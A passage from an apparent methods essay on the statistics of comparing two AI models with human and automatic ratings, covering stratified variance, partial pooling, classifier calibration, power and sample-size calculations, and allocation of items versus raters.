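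Evaluators must choose the pairs before seeing the results, because pairing items with similar results guarantees small gaps, even if the categories have nothing in common. Sorting the ten differences from lowest to highest and pairing them in that order would give a standard error of 0.31 and a T of 1.9 instead of the ordinary 1.5. The worst pairing gives a standard error of 0.50. Mosaferi (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach for the Variance of Fine Stratification*, says that statisticians should form the pairs before selecting the sample, using information such as the location or size of the strata.

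Earlier data can help a great deal in choosing which categories to pair. Ernst, Huggins and Bailie (1986), in *Two New Variance Estimation Techniques*, paired 378 strata of the US Current Population Survey to minimise the bias across eight characteristics, such as unemployment. On their scale, where lower is better, random pairs scored about 1.05, pairs of similarly sized strata scored 0.65, and the best pairs they could compute from the 1980 census scored 0.06. To see how well those pairs worked on data from ten years earlier, they applied them to the 1970 census, and the score was still only 0.11. For a comparison of models, the nearest equivalent would be category results from a test of earlier versions of A and B, if they exist.

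The best group size is less clear. Mosaferi's 2021 paper calls pairs the safe choice because a study by Rust and Kalton found that larger groups increase the bias. The 2015 paper cites the same study as finding that more collapsing is desirable when the sample is small. These findings are compatible because larger groups make the estimate more biased but also more stable. In the extreme case, putting all ten categories in one group gives the ordinary standard error. The survey regression procedure in the statistics package SAS uses a single group by default when several strata have one unit each.

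Mosaferi's 2015 simulations included a design with ten strata, one unit in each, grouped into five pairs. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean only 89% to 92% of the time, even though the variance estimate was unbiased or too large on average. Five differences within pairs are too few to estimate a standard error reliably. With ten categories, I would therefore use the ordinary standard error unless earlier results gave a good reason for particular pairs.

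Newer methods avoid collapsing strata. *Bayesian Estimation of Variance under Fine Stratification via Mean-Variance Smoothing* (2026) fits smooth curves to the means and variances of the strata together. This makes sense for areas that can be ordered by income or population, but recipes, posters and contracts have no obvious order.

### A second item in each category

With two random items from each category, the problem mostly goes away. The standard error of the overall mean for fixed categories is then

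SE = √[Σ(dⱼ₁ − dⱼ₂)²] / (2C)

The calculation is the same as for collapsed pairs, since there are now 2C items. But both items in a pair now belong to the same category, so differences between categories can't inflate the gaps.

The second items also allow separate estimates of V and W. The gaps within categories give an estimate of W. The variance of the category averages estimates V + W/2, so subtracting half of the estimated W gives an estimate of V. If B also won on a second event poster by four points, event posters would start to look like a real strength of B, whereas a result near zero would suggest that the first prompt or output was unusual.

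Two items are still very few for a claim about one category. With W = 1.0, the standard error of a category's average would be √(1.0/2) = 0.71, which is larger than most of the differences in the invented comparison. Getting a significant result in every category would take many more items.

If the office can test only ten items, it can merge its ten kinds of work into five broader ones and draw two requests from each. Mosaferi's 2015 paper compares these designs. In one simulated population, merging ten strata into five raised the true variance of the mean by about 10%. In others, merging strata with similar means made no difference, while merging strata with different means raised the variance by up to 17%. These increases are modest, and drawing two requests per category gives a variance estimate that needs no assumption about which categories are alike. Some survey statisticians prefer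 two units per stratum for this reason.

Another option is to add a second item in only some categories. Adding one to each of five randomly chosen categories would give five gaps, and so a rough estimate of W if the other categories vary about as much. Pashley and Miratrix have a more cautious method for such mixed experiments, which estimates the variance separately for blocks with and without repeated units and then combines the two estimates.

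Cochran shows that, for a given budget, the best number of items in a category is proportional to the category's weight times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the cost per item. Suppose legal memos make up half of an office's work and nine other kinds of document share the rest equally. If all kinds have the same standard deviation and cost per item, the test set should have nine memos for each item of any other kind. With eighteen items divided this way, the overall mean has 40% of the variance it would have with twenty items, two of each kind.

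### Partial pooling

Some readers will want an estimate for each category anyway. There are two simple ones. With no pooling, each category gets its own result, so B's advantage is 4 points on event posters and −2/3 on floor plans. With complete pooling, every category gets the overall mean of 0.60. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each category's result towards the overall mean:

estimate for category j = d̄ + w(d̄ⱼ − d̄), where w = V / (V + W/m)

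Here d̄ⱼ is the average of the items in the category. If categories differ a lot and prompts within them are alike, w is close to 1 and the category's estimate stays close to d̄ⱼ. If most of the variation is within categories, w is close to 0. w also increases with the number of items in the category.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which is about when a model evaluation has collected enough answers, recommends partial pooling across test items. It argues that this gives more stable overall estimates than pooling the items completely or not at all, particularly when some items have more answers than others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had help from a language model with people who had only the internet, on five tasks. The researchers analysed the tasks both separately and with partial pooling, and chose a partially pooled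 model because it predicted held-out results well.

Both applications have repeated observations within the units they pool: several answers to an item, or several participants on a task. When m = 1, the data give only the sum V + W, so w has to come from an assumption. Here are the estimates for two categories under three assumptions, all of which fit the total variance of 1.70 equally well:

| Assumed V | Assumed W | w | Event poster | Floor plan |
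|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 3.60 | −0.52 |

B is better at floor plans under the first assumption and worse under the third. Bayesian software will still produce an estimate and an interval, because the analyst supplies a prior, a distribution of plausible values for V and W. But with one item per category, the split between V and W depends almost entirely on that prior or on the assumed shapes of the distributions. Readers should therefore see how the estimates change when the prior or the shapes change.

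Repeated outputs and several raters can be used to estimate the size of e, which gives a lower limit on W, but not to separate u from c.

### Many automatic ratings and a few human ones

Another way to get results for each category is to use many more prompts and have language models or other programs rate most of the outputs. Experts then rate a small sample, which shows how far the automatic ratings can be trusted.

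Automatic ratings can be precise but wrong. In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) had each of three language models write 10,000 short stories with a requested mood, and each of three image generators make 10,000 pictures with a requested number of animals. People checked 100 outputs from each generator, and automatic classifiers rated all of them. For one language model, people judged 80% of the sample successful, while GPT-5 rated about 74% of the full set successful. For a weak image generator, people judged 5% of the sample successful, while one classifier rated none of the full set successful and the other two rated about 10% and 9% successful.

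The bias has a simple form. If p is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the classifier accepts, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the classifier will report about

q = tp + f(1 − p)

For example, with p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it reports 0.34. We could solve for p if we knew t and f, but they have to be estimated from the 100 human labels. Saaro and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian model that estimates all three together and carries the uncertainty about t and f into the estimate of p. They also found that the same classifier made different errors on different generators, so each generator needs its own calibration. Comparing A and B would need expert ratings of both models' outputs.

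Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, developed a more ambitious method that gives results for categories and even for single prompts. They assume that a small number of underlying skills, ten in their experiments, explains how well a model does on a prompt in the eyes of a given rater:

score = Σ (model's strength in a skill) × (prompt's demand for it) × (rater's weight on it)

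The sum runs over the ten skills. The method first uses only automatic ratings to estimate the strengths of the models and the demands of the prompts. It then holds those estimates fixed and uses the human ratings to estimate how much weight people put on each skill and the thresholds between rating levels. This second stage can work with few human ratings because it has only a few numbers to estimate. For a category, Maia Polo and colleagues find the single mix of skills that best summarises its prompts, and score the models on that mix.

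The researchers tested category rankings on two existing benchmarks, with four models in each. Gecko has about 1,000 prompts for images and 18,000 human comparisons. They used a part of BigGen Bench with 695 text prompts and 2,780 human ratings. With 10% of the human ratings, they could distinguish some models within individual categories. On Gecko, for instance, the image model Imagen was significantly worse than SDXL on "additive" prompts, which test counting, but the difference between them on compositional prompts was not significant. The order of the models stayed roughly the same when they used all the human ratings.

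This is encouraging, but 10% is still about 1,800 human comparisons on Gecko and 278 ratings on BigGen Bench. The categories also had more than one prompt each, with 11 and 10 in the two Gecko categories. So the method reduces human ratings per prompt, to an average of less than half a rating on BigGen Bench, but it doesn't remove the need for several prompts per category.

It can fail in several ways:

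- **The category doesn't hang together.** One mix of skills can't summarise prompts that demand very different ones. Gecko's 100 prompts about landmarks were no more alike than a random group might be, and nor were BigGen Bench's ten prompts on honesty. Maia Polo and colleagues reported rankings only for the most cohesive categories, and suggest splitting large, generic ones.
- **The automatic raters are near-copies with the wrong priorities.** In simulations with 20 raters, a shared bias did little harm if the raters were otherwise diverse. When they were nearly identical and attended to something unrelated to human preferences, the error roughly doubled.
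- **The intervals are too narrow.** The simplest intervals treat the first stage as exact. In simulations with 500 prompts and 500 human ratings, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 92% of the time. Repeating both stages on simulated data raised coverage to between 93% and 99% across the settings tested, with intervals 15% to 24% wider.
- **The claim compares categories.** Scores for different categories are hard to compare because the method puts each category's mix of skills on its own scale. It can rank models on data charts and rank them on photographs, but it isn't suited to showing that B's lead is bigger on charts.

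The method also uses one set of human weights for all prompts. If experts care about misleading axes on data charts but no automatic rater checks for them, expert ratings of memos and recipes won't reveal the problem. An office that wants to rely on automatic ratings for data charts should have experts rate both models' outputs on several chart prompts chosen at random from the larger set.

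## Calculating how many test items are needed

In the invented comparison, B led by 0.60 points with a standard error of 0.41, and ten items were too few to distinguish that lead from chance. The number of items needed depends on the smallest difference the office cares about, how much the difference varies from item to item, and how often the office is willing to be wrong.

### The calculation for ratings

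1. Choose the smallest difference that matters, Δ. This is a decision about the work rather than a forecast of the result. If switching to B would cost the office a week of retraining, a lead of 0.1 points probably isn't worth it, and the test doesn't need to detect one.
2. Estimate s², the variance of the difference between the models from item to item. The best source is an earlier test with similar prompts and the same number of raters per item.
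3. Set the error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models don't differ, and 80% or 90% power when the true difference is Δ.
4. Solve for n.

The formula for n comes from comparing two points on the bell curve. A large test finds B's lead significant when the mean difference is above 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is Δ, the mean will be above Δ − 0.84 SE in 80% of tests, because 80% of the bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the power is 80% when

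Δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, or Δ = 2.80 SE

Substituting s/√n for SE and squaring both sides gives

n = 7.85 s² / Δ²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the multiplier becomes 10.5. The ten invented differences have a variance of 1.70, so the office would need about this many items:

| Smallest difference that matters | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 13 | 18 |
| 0.6 points | 37 | 50 |
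| 0.5 points | 53 | 71 |
| 0.3 points | 148 | 198 |

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of items needed. If each comparison takes an expert an hour, as in GDPval, and three experts judge every item, 37 items take 111 hours of expert time and 148 items take 444.

The same formula gives the smallest difference that an existing test could reliably detect. For ten items, it is 2.80 × 0.41 = 1.15 points. This is slightly too low because the formula assumes the variance is known, while the office has to estimate it from the same items. Correcting for this adds about two items to each number in the table and raises the detectable difference for ten items to about 1.3 points.

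The table overstates the number of items needed for another reason. The office's ten kinds of work are fixed, so if it draws the same number of requests from each, only the variation within categories matters. W was 1.0 or 1.5 under the two divisions of the variance used earlier, so detecting 0.6 points would take 22 or 33 items, which in practice means three or four requests of each kind. But the office can't determine W from a test with one item per category, so 37 is the safer figure until it knows W.

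### Planning from a pilot of ten

The figure of 37 is very uncertain because the variance was estimated from only ten items. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 9s² divided by the true variance has a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, so it will be between 2.70 and 19.02 in 95% of tests. Here 9s² is 15.29, so the true variance could plausibly be as low as 15.29/19.02 = 0.80 or as high as 15.29/2.70 = 5.66. The office would need 18 items for the lower variance and 124 for the higher one.

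A cautious planner would use a variance from the upper part of this range. For example, the one-sided 80% confidence limit is 2.84, which gives 62 items.

These limits assume normally distributed data, and the event poster makes that doubtful. Without the poster, the variance of the other nine differences is 0.31 and the formula gives 7 items instead of 37. If one prompt in ten produces a gap like the poster's, a pilot of ten prompts has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of them, and an office relying on that pilot would plan a test that was far too small.

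Taking Δ from the pilot is even riskier. The observed lead of 0.60 has a simple 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.4. If the true lead is 0.3, a test with 37 items has only about 29% power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) also warns against calculating an experiment's power from its observed effect, and recommends calculating power for a range of possible effects before collecting the data.

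### The calculation for preferences

Experts often just pick the better output. The quantity of interest is then the win rate p, and the effect size is its margin over one half, δ = p − 0.5. A judgment that is 1 when B wins and 0 when A wins has a variance of about 1/4 when the models are close. Putting 1/4 into the formula for ratings gives the rule in Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*:

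n = 2.63 / δ² for 90% power

For 80% power the multiplier is 1.96, which happens to be the same number as the familiar one from the bell curve.

| True win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |
| 80% | 22 | 29 |

These numbers leave out ties, which become more common as the models get closer. In the public votes that Lee analysed, the median tie rate was 21% for pairs of models within ten points of an even split. At that rate, getting 263 decisive judgments would take about 333 in total.

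The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. Several people's judgments of the same prompt aren't, so for a general claim n has to count prompts. The invented comparison has thirty pairs of ratings, but its n is ten. Lee gives the variance of a mean of n judgments whose correlation with each other is ρ:

Var = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, the variance of the mean approaches σ²ρ instead of zero. So if a thousand judges all rate one prompt and the correlation ρ between their judgments is 0.01, their judgments are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones. With a more realistic correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about three.

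### How close real models are

Lee applied the formula to existing votes to see how many judgments typical comparisons need. One source was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers. Nearly every vote on a given pair of models had its own prompt, so the number of judgments was effectively the number of prompts. Among the 34 pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 32 points, which takes 26 judgments to detect. But six pairs were within ten points of an even split, and the median pair among those six would need about 500 judgments.

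The pattern was similar in three other datasets. In MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts, 3 of 15 pairs were within ten points. The same was true of 14% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, an image collection, and 41% of pairs in BigCodeArena, where people could run the code before voting. In each dataset, the typical close comparison would need more than a thousand judgments.

The image and code percentages are unreliable, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive judgments. If a model's true win rate is 70%, it will win only four to six of ten judgments in 34% of such comparisons, making the two models look close. If the models are equal, one of them will still win at least seven of the ten judgments in 34% of comparisons.

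Lee also argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect, because preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench. I don't find this convincing, because Chatbot Arena has only one vote per prompt, so we can't separate variation between prompts from chance variation between votes. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, so averaging them can remove some of the chance variation. The median margin was also smaller in MT-Bench, at 28.5 points, though the two sets contain different pairs. Even if curation helps, the result applies only to the curated kind of prompt.

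The office might also save judgments by trying a few prompts of each type and then concentrating on the types where the models seem to differ most. Lee proves that no such scheme does substantially better than sampling in proportion when the differences are spread evenly over the types. When Lee replayed the existing votes, the scheme raised average power in MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1% and gave no gain in Chatbot Arena. Concentrating on some types would also change what the office is measuring, since its ordinary work includes the prompts that both models handle equally well.

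### Does a pilot of 50 judgments help?

Lee recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments and using its margin in the formula. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 judgments, a margin of 0.06 over an even split, so the full test needs about 731 judgments.

A pilot with 28 wins out of 50 is compatible with true win rates from about 42% to 69%. At 69%, just over 70 judgments would be enough to detect the difference. At 50% there is no difference to find, and below that the other model is better. Doubling the pilot doesn't help much, because 56 wins out of 100 are still compatible with rates from 46% to 65%.

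We can check the advice by supposing that B's true win rate is 60%, which makes the right answer 263. Under the binomial distribution, a pilot with 50 judgments would recommend less than half the necessary number about 24% of the time and more than double it about 32% of the time. It would therefore be wrong by more than a factor of two in over half of cases.

A pilot can still rule out a very large advantage. If B's true win rate were 80%, 28 or fewer wins out of 50 would be extremely unlikely. A pilot can also show how common ties are, how long judging takes and whether the experts understand the instructions. But the margin in the formula should be the smallest one that would change the office's decision.

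### What ten items can detect

For ten items there is no need for an approximation. If the models were equally good, each item would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one would be 22/1,024, or 2.1%. For eight to two it is 10.9%. So at the 5% level one model has to win at least nine of the ten items, and the power is the probability that this happens:

| True win rate of B | Power with ten items |
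|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 65% | 9% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

B won seven of the ten items in the invented comparison. If its true win rate is also 70%, the office would miss the difference in about six out of seven tests of this size.

The same calculation applies within a category. At a true win rate of 80%, at least 20 items are needed for 80% power. B then needs 15 wins and gets them 80.4% of the time. With five items in a category, the result isn't significant even if one model wins all five, since the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Adding items can also reduce the power slightly, because the number of wins needed for significance must be a whole number. At a win rate of 80%, 17 items give 76% power but 19 give only 67%.

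An office that wants to make a separate claim about each of its ten kinds of work therefore needs 200 items, which is enough to detect only large advantages. If it also lowers the significance threshold because it is running ten tests, it needs more than 300.

Comparing a model's lead across categories takes even more items. Suppose the variance within each category is 1.0 on the rating scale. Showing that B leads by 0.6 points on data charts takes about 22 charts. Showing that its lead is 0.6 points larger on charts than on photographs takes about 44 of each, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of both averages.

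### Removing items until the differences disappear

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) shows how real results change when the number of items falls. The study tested how much five image models vary their pictures of the same concept. It used 86 concepts, each with one attribute that should vary, such as the colour of an apple. For each concept and pair of models, five people judged each of ten pairs of image sets.

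Albuquerque and colleagues collected 24,591 annotations, including pilots, but didn't treat them as independent in the significance tests. They took the most common rating for each pair of sets, then combined the ten pairs into a single result per concept. The tests counted how many concepts each model won, so n was at most 86.

They then removed concepts at random and reran the tests. With 74 concepts, the conclusions stayed the same. As the set shrank to 64, 54 and 24 concepts, fewer differences were significant, and the tests eventually stopped distinguishing Imagen 3 from its predecessor, Imagen 2.5.

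Under the binomial distribution, a model needs to win about 53 of 86 concepts (62%) for a significant result if there are no ties. With 24 concepts, it needs to win 18 (75%). A model that is better on two thirds of all concepts would therefore usually reach significance with the full set of 86 but not with 24.

Results from a single random subset of each size also depend heavily on chance. Lee instead drew many random samples of each size from existing votes and recorded how often the result was significant, which gives a curve of power against sample size. The same can be done by sampling whole items from a large earlier test. This method assumes that the difference found in the earlier test is the true one, so it may overestimate power if that test was small.

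### Power by simulation

The formulas don't cover designs with unequal categories, several raters and occasional extreme items. Card and colleagues recommend simulation for such cases. The idea is to invent a world in which the difference is known, run the planned test in it many times and count how often the test finds the difference. For the office, this would work as follows:

1. Assume a true average lead for B, such as 0.6 points.
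2. Draw a category effect, a prompt effect and chance variation for each item, using assumed variances. To allow for surprises like the event poster, give one prompt in ten a much larger effect.
3. Turn the results into ratings from 1 to 7 by the planned number of experts.
4. Run exactly the significance test that the office intends to use.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The power is the share of runs in which the test is significant and favours B.
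6. Change the number of items until the power is high enough, then try less favourable variances.

Rerunning the simulation with B's lead set to zero is also worthwhile. If the test is significant in much more than 5% of those runs, it is unsuitable for these data, whatever its power.

In the simplest example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer system B. A sample of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. A power simulation takes minutes on a laptop, but choosing believable variances for it is hard, especially for someone who has only ever tested one item per category.

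### Earlier findings on rating studies

Card and colleagues used simulation to assess how researchers evaluated language systems in 2019. In papers from that year's EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, they found 117 comparisons in which people had rated a new system and its best rival. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three raters per item, though researchers didn't report this number for a third of the experiments. In the wider set of human evaluations that Card and colleagues examined, researchers reported a significance test for only 24%.

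Realistic variances came from mixed-effects models fitted to several large sets of ratings. These models estimate separately how much items and raters differ in general and how much they differ in their response to each system. Under the high-variance settings, which were typical of most of the data, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least a fifth of the rating scale, or 1.2 points on the office's scale from 1 to 7. Under the low-variance settings, the same design still couldn't reliably detect a difference of a twentieth of the scale, or 0.3 points.

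These results date from when systems made obvious mistakes and crowdworkers often rated single sentences, so the variances may not apply to expert ratings of a contract or a floor plan. But the office has a tenth as many items, so it would have too few even if the variances were several times too large.

*What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) found that the choice of analysis also affects how many items are needed. Averaging ratings treats them as interval data, which assumes that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 5 to 6. An ordinal model assumes only that raters have a sense of quality and that each rating covers some range of it, and it estimates where those ranges begin and end. The ordinal model detected true differences more often in every simulated setting, and with 50 items it did about as well as the interval model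 with 100.

That is a large saving, but Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from the same kind of ordinal model they recommend, which favors it. They also ran only 100 simulated experiments per setting, so each power estimate could be off by several percentage points. With ten items and a seven-point scale, an ordinal model would have to estimate six boundaries as well as the variation among items and raters, so the office may not get the same benefit. Clearer instructions may help more. One of their data sets came from repeating an earlier study with more detailed guidance, and the raters in the repeat agreed more.

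Even with perfect ratings, detecting a small difference between systems can take many test items. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, imagined an annotator who gives every translation exactly the score that people would give it on average. Detecting a one-point difference between two translation systems on a 100-point scale would still take at least 10,000 of this annotator's judgments, because translation quality varies from sentence to sentence. For comparison, the top five Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 competition were less than three points apart.

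The figure of 10,000 is high partly because Wei and Jia required 95% power and treated the two systems' scores as separate groups. A paired comparison would need fewer sentences, and half as many if the two systems' scores on the same sentence have a correlation of 0.5.

### When a few judgments are enough

A large test set may be unnecessary when one model is obviously better. For example, it doesn't take 200 posters to see that one of the models can't spell. Linguists have argued about a similar question, because much of their evidence consists of judgments about whether a sentence sounds natural.

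*Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research* (Gibson and Fedorenko, 2010) criticised the common practice of judging one sentence or pair of sentences and perhaps asking a few colleagues. One pair can't show whether a difference comes from the grammatical construction or from the particular words. Test sets with one example per category have the same confound. Researchers' judgements may also be biased towards what their theory predicts. For example, several theories tried to explain why "What did who buy where?" supposedly sounds better than "What did who buy?", but experiments didn't find that difference.

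In *Quantitative methods alone are not enough*, Culicover and Jackendoff (2010) replied that requiring experiments for every judgment would cripple the field. They compared clear linguistic judgments to visual illusions such as the Necker cube, which convince people without any statistics. They also thought the experiment on "What did who buy?" lacked a necessary control, which more participants wouldn't have fixed.

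Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, tested how often the informal method goes wrong by running experiments on 148 contrasts between better and worse sentences published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. When participants had to choose between the two sentences, 140 of the contrasts (95%) were significant in the expected direction. This supports the informal method, at least for contrasts that had already passed review.

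Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, repeated the exercise with 100 other contrasts from the same journal and got similar results. But they were less reassured by the error rate, because a typical paper had 33 examples and would contain one or two questionable judgments if 5% were wrong. The effects also ranged continuously from very large to nonexistent. In about half of the contrasts, over 90% of choices went in the expected direction, and two contrasts had significant effects in the wrong direction.

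*Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments* (Sprouse and Almeida, 2017) estimates power, the probability that an experiment detects a real difference, for four kinds of judgment task with 5 to 100 participants. The estimates use 50 real phenomena with effects of different sizes, so that linguists can match the size of an experiment to the effect they expect.

For large effects, Mahowald and colleagues propose a test in which five people each judge a different pair of sentences. If all five choose the expected sentence, the researcher can expect about 91% of choices in a full experiment to agree, with a 95% interval from 75% to 100%. They checked this by repeatedly drawing five judgments from their own data. None of the unanimous draws came from a contrast that was significant in the wrong direction. When the true preference was above 90%, the five judgments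 were unanimous 77% of the time.

So a few judgments can be enough, but the rule depends on conditions that model comparisons often don't meet. Each of the five judgments must be about a different item, so five experts judging one event poster wouldn't qualify. The researcher must also be confident of the answer beforehand. The calculation starts from the record of published contrasts, which is treated as roughly equivalent to six earlier judgments in favour of the expected sentence and one against. Without that record, Mahowald and colleagues say, reaching the same lower limit of 75% would take twelve unanimous judgments.

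B has no comparable record in its favour. If we first treat every win rate as equally likely, five wins on five different posters give an expected win rate of 86% and a lower limit of only 61%. That may be enough for an office that just needs to pick a model for its posters. If even one of the five experts prefers A, Mahowald and colleagues advise looking at what was different about that item and then running a larger experiment.

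## Dividing the budget among items, raters and repeated outputs

The invented comparison has 30 judgments, where one judgment is one expert rating both models' outputs for one prompt. Suppose the office can now collect 300. It could recruit 27 more experts, add 90 prompts, or have each model answer every prompt ten times. These plans all take the same rating time, but some reduce the standard error much more than others.

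### Items and raters

Suppose R experts all judge the same N items. Expert j's rating of B minus their rating of A on item i has four parts:

dᵢⱼ = δ + aᵢ + bⱼ + rᵢⱼ

δ is B's average advantage, and aᵢ is the extra advantage or disadvantage that all the experts see on item i. The term bⱼ is how much expert j favours B across all items, perhaps because they like its layouts. It doesn't include the expert's severity, which cancels out. The term rᵢⱼ is the remainder, such as one expert's dislike of a particular poster or a lapse of attention.

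The overall mean contains a different number of independent draws of each part:

1. There are N values of a. More experts don't help here, because they all see the same items.
2. There are R values of b. More items don't help, because the same experts judge them all.
3. There are N × R values of r, one for each judgment.

If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

Var(d̄) = item variance / N + rater variance / R + residual variance / (NR)

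Suppose the three variances are 1.0, 0.1 and 1.5. The averages of three experts would then vary from item to item with a variance of 1.0 + 1.5/3 = 1.5, which is close to the 1.70 in the invented data. Three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Judgments | Item term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 3 raters | 30 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.43 |
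| 10 items, 30 raters | 300 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| 100 items, 3 raters | 300 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.22 |

Using ten times as many experts reduces the standard error by less than a quarter, while using ten times as many prompts roughly halves it. With unlimited experts the last two terms vanish, but the standard error is still √(1.0/10) = 0.32, and thirty experts already bring it close to that limit. Adding prompts has a limit too, since with three experts the standard error can't fall below √(0.1/3) = 0.18 however many prompts they judge.

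The ordinary standard error is calculated from the spread of the item averages, so it leaves out the rater term. The same three experts rate all ten items, and an expert who favours B raises every average without adding to the spread. With these variances, the ordinary formula gives about 0.39 instead of 0.43. The 0.39 is right for a claim about these three experts, but slightly too small for a claim about experts like them.

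If the budget limits only the total number of judgments, NR, the best design makes the item term equal to the rater term. The residual term depends only on NR, so it is the same for every split. The product of the item and rater terms also depends only on NR, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. For 300 judgments, the best design has about 50 prompts and six experts, or 60 and five, with a standard error of 0.20.

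### The ceiling on power

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, worked out how this limit affects power in experiments where a sample of people respond to a sample of stimuli. When everyone responds to the same stimuli, adding participants moves power toward a maximum that depends on the stimuli and can be low, although many researchers expect it to approach 100%.

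By the approximate formula for power, the office would have just under a 50% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.6 points with ten prompts, even with unlimited experts. With 100 prompts and three experts, the chance would be 78%.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny later extended their method to more designs in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017). They plot power for a study in which participants judge two groups of faces and the true difference between the groups is medium-sized. If faces account for 30% of the variance, their formula gives a maximum power of about 20% with eight faces and 70% with 32. Each face belongs to only one group, so differences in the faces' overall level count as noise. Comparing models on the same prompts would remove that noise.

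Judd and colleagues suggest that it is usually best to enlarge the sample with the larger variance or, if the variances are similar, the smaller sample. An experiment with 300 participants and ten stimuli gains more from ten extra stimuli than from ten extra participants. Researchers often do the reverse. In one research area that Judd and colleagues cite, the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets.

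Their online power calculator is useful for planning, but its variances are on a different scale. It codes the two conditions as +1 and −1, so its item and rater variances describe half the difference between the models. Anyone entering the values above would have to divide them by four first.

### Giving experts different items

The formula assumes that every expert judges every item. Judd and colleagues point out that, for the same number of responses per participant, giving each participant different stimuli always provides more statistical power. In their example, 30 participants give 15 responses each, so the experiment uses 15 stimuli if everyone sees the same ones and 450 if everyone sees different ones. If 450 is too many to prepare, the researchers can split the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 stimuli, for a total of 45.

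The office could do the same with its three experts. If each judges ten different prompts, there are still only thirty judgments but now thirty prompts, and the variance of the mean is

1.0/30 + 0.1/3 + 1.5/30 = 0.117

which gives a standard error of 0.34 instead of 0.43. The thirty prompts could include three of each kind of work, so the office would also learn something about variation within categories.

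This only works if prompts are easy to prepare. It also leaves no overlap between the experts, so the office can't tell how much they disagree or notice that one of them has misunderstood the instructions. A sensible compromise is to have all three judge the outputs for a few prompts and divide up the rest. Each expert must be able to judge every kind of work in their share, which may be hard to arrange for contracts and floor plans.

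### Why some studies recommend more ratings per item

Two simulation studies seem to give the opposite advice. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that as many as 100 responses per item could be better than spreading the same budget over more items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a follow-up, looked for the smallest budget that gave a significant result and for the best way to divide it. They used two of the measures below on several existing data sets:

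| Data | Matching the majority vote: total, per item | Matching the full range of answers: total, per item |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 |
| Offensive posts | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 |
| Tweets about changing jobs | 500, 100 | 250, 240 |

The last column implies very few items. A budget of 1,000 responses at 120 per item covers about eight comments, and a budget of 250 at 240 per item covers a single tweet. Using one item should be the worst choice by the reasoning of Westfall and colleagues.

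The simulated models explain most of this. Pandita and colleagues made A a perfect imitation of the human raters on every item. B's answers came from a mixture:

B's distribution = (1 − ε) × human distribution + ε × random noise

with ε = 0.3 for the results above. Homan and colleagues similarly compared a near-perfect model with a disturbed copy. Since B is never truly better than A on any item, one item is enough to find out which model is better, given enough responses. Real models differ in their strengths, as the invented event poster and floor plan illustrate, and then a single item can point the wrong way.

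The formula for the mean gives similar advice if we set the item variance to zero. Only the rater and residual terms remain, and for a fixed number of judgments only the rater term can shrink, so the whole budget should go on more raters. However, the simulations treat the responses as anonymous and independent, which removes the rater term as well. The division of the budget would then not affect the precision of a simple mean, so the preference for many responses must come from the measure.

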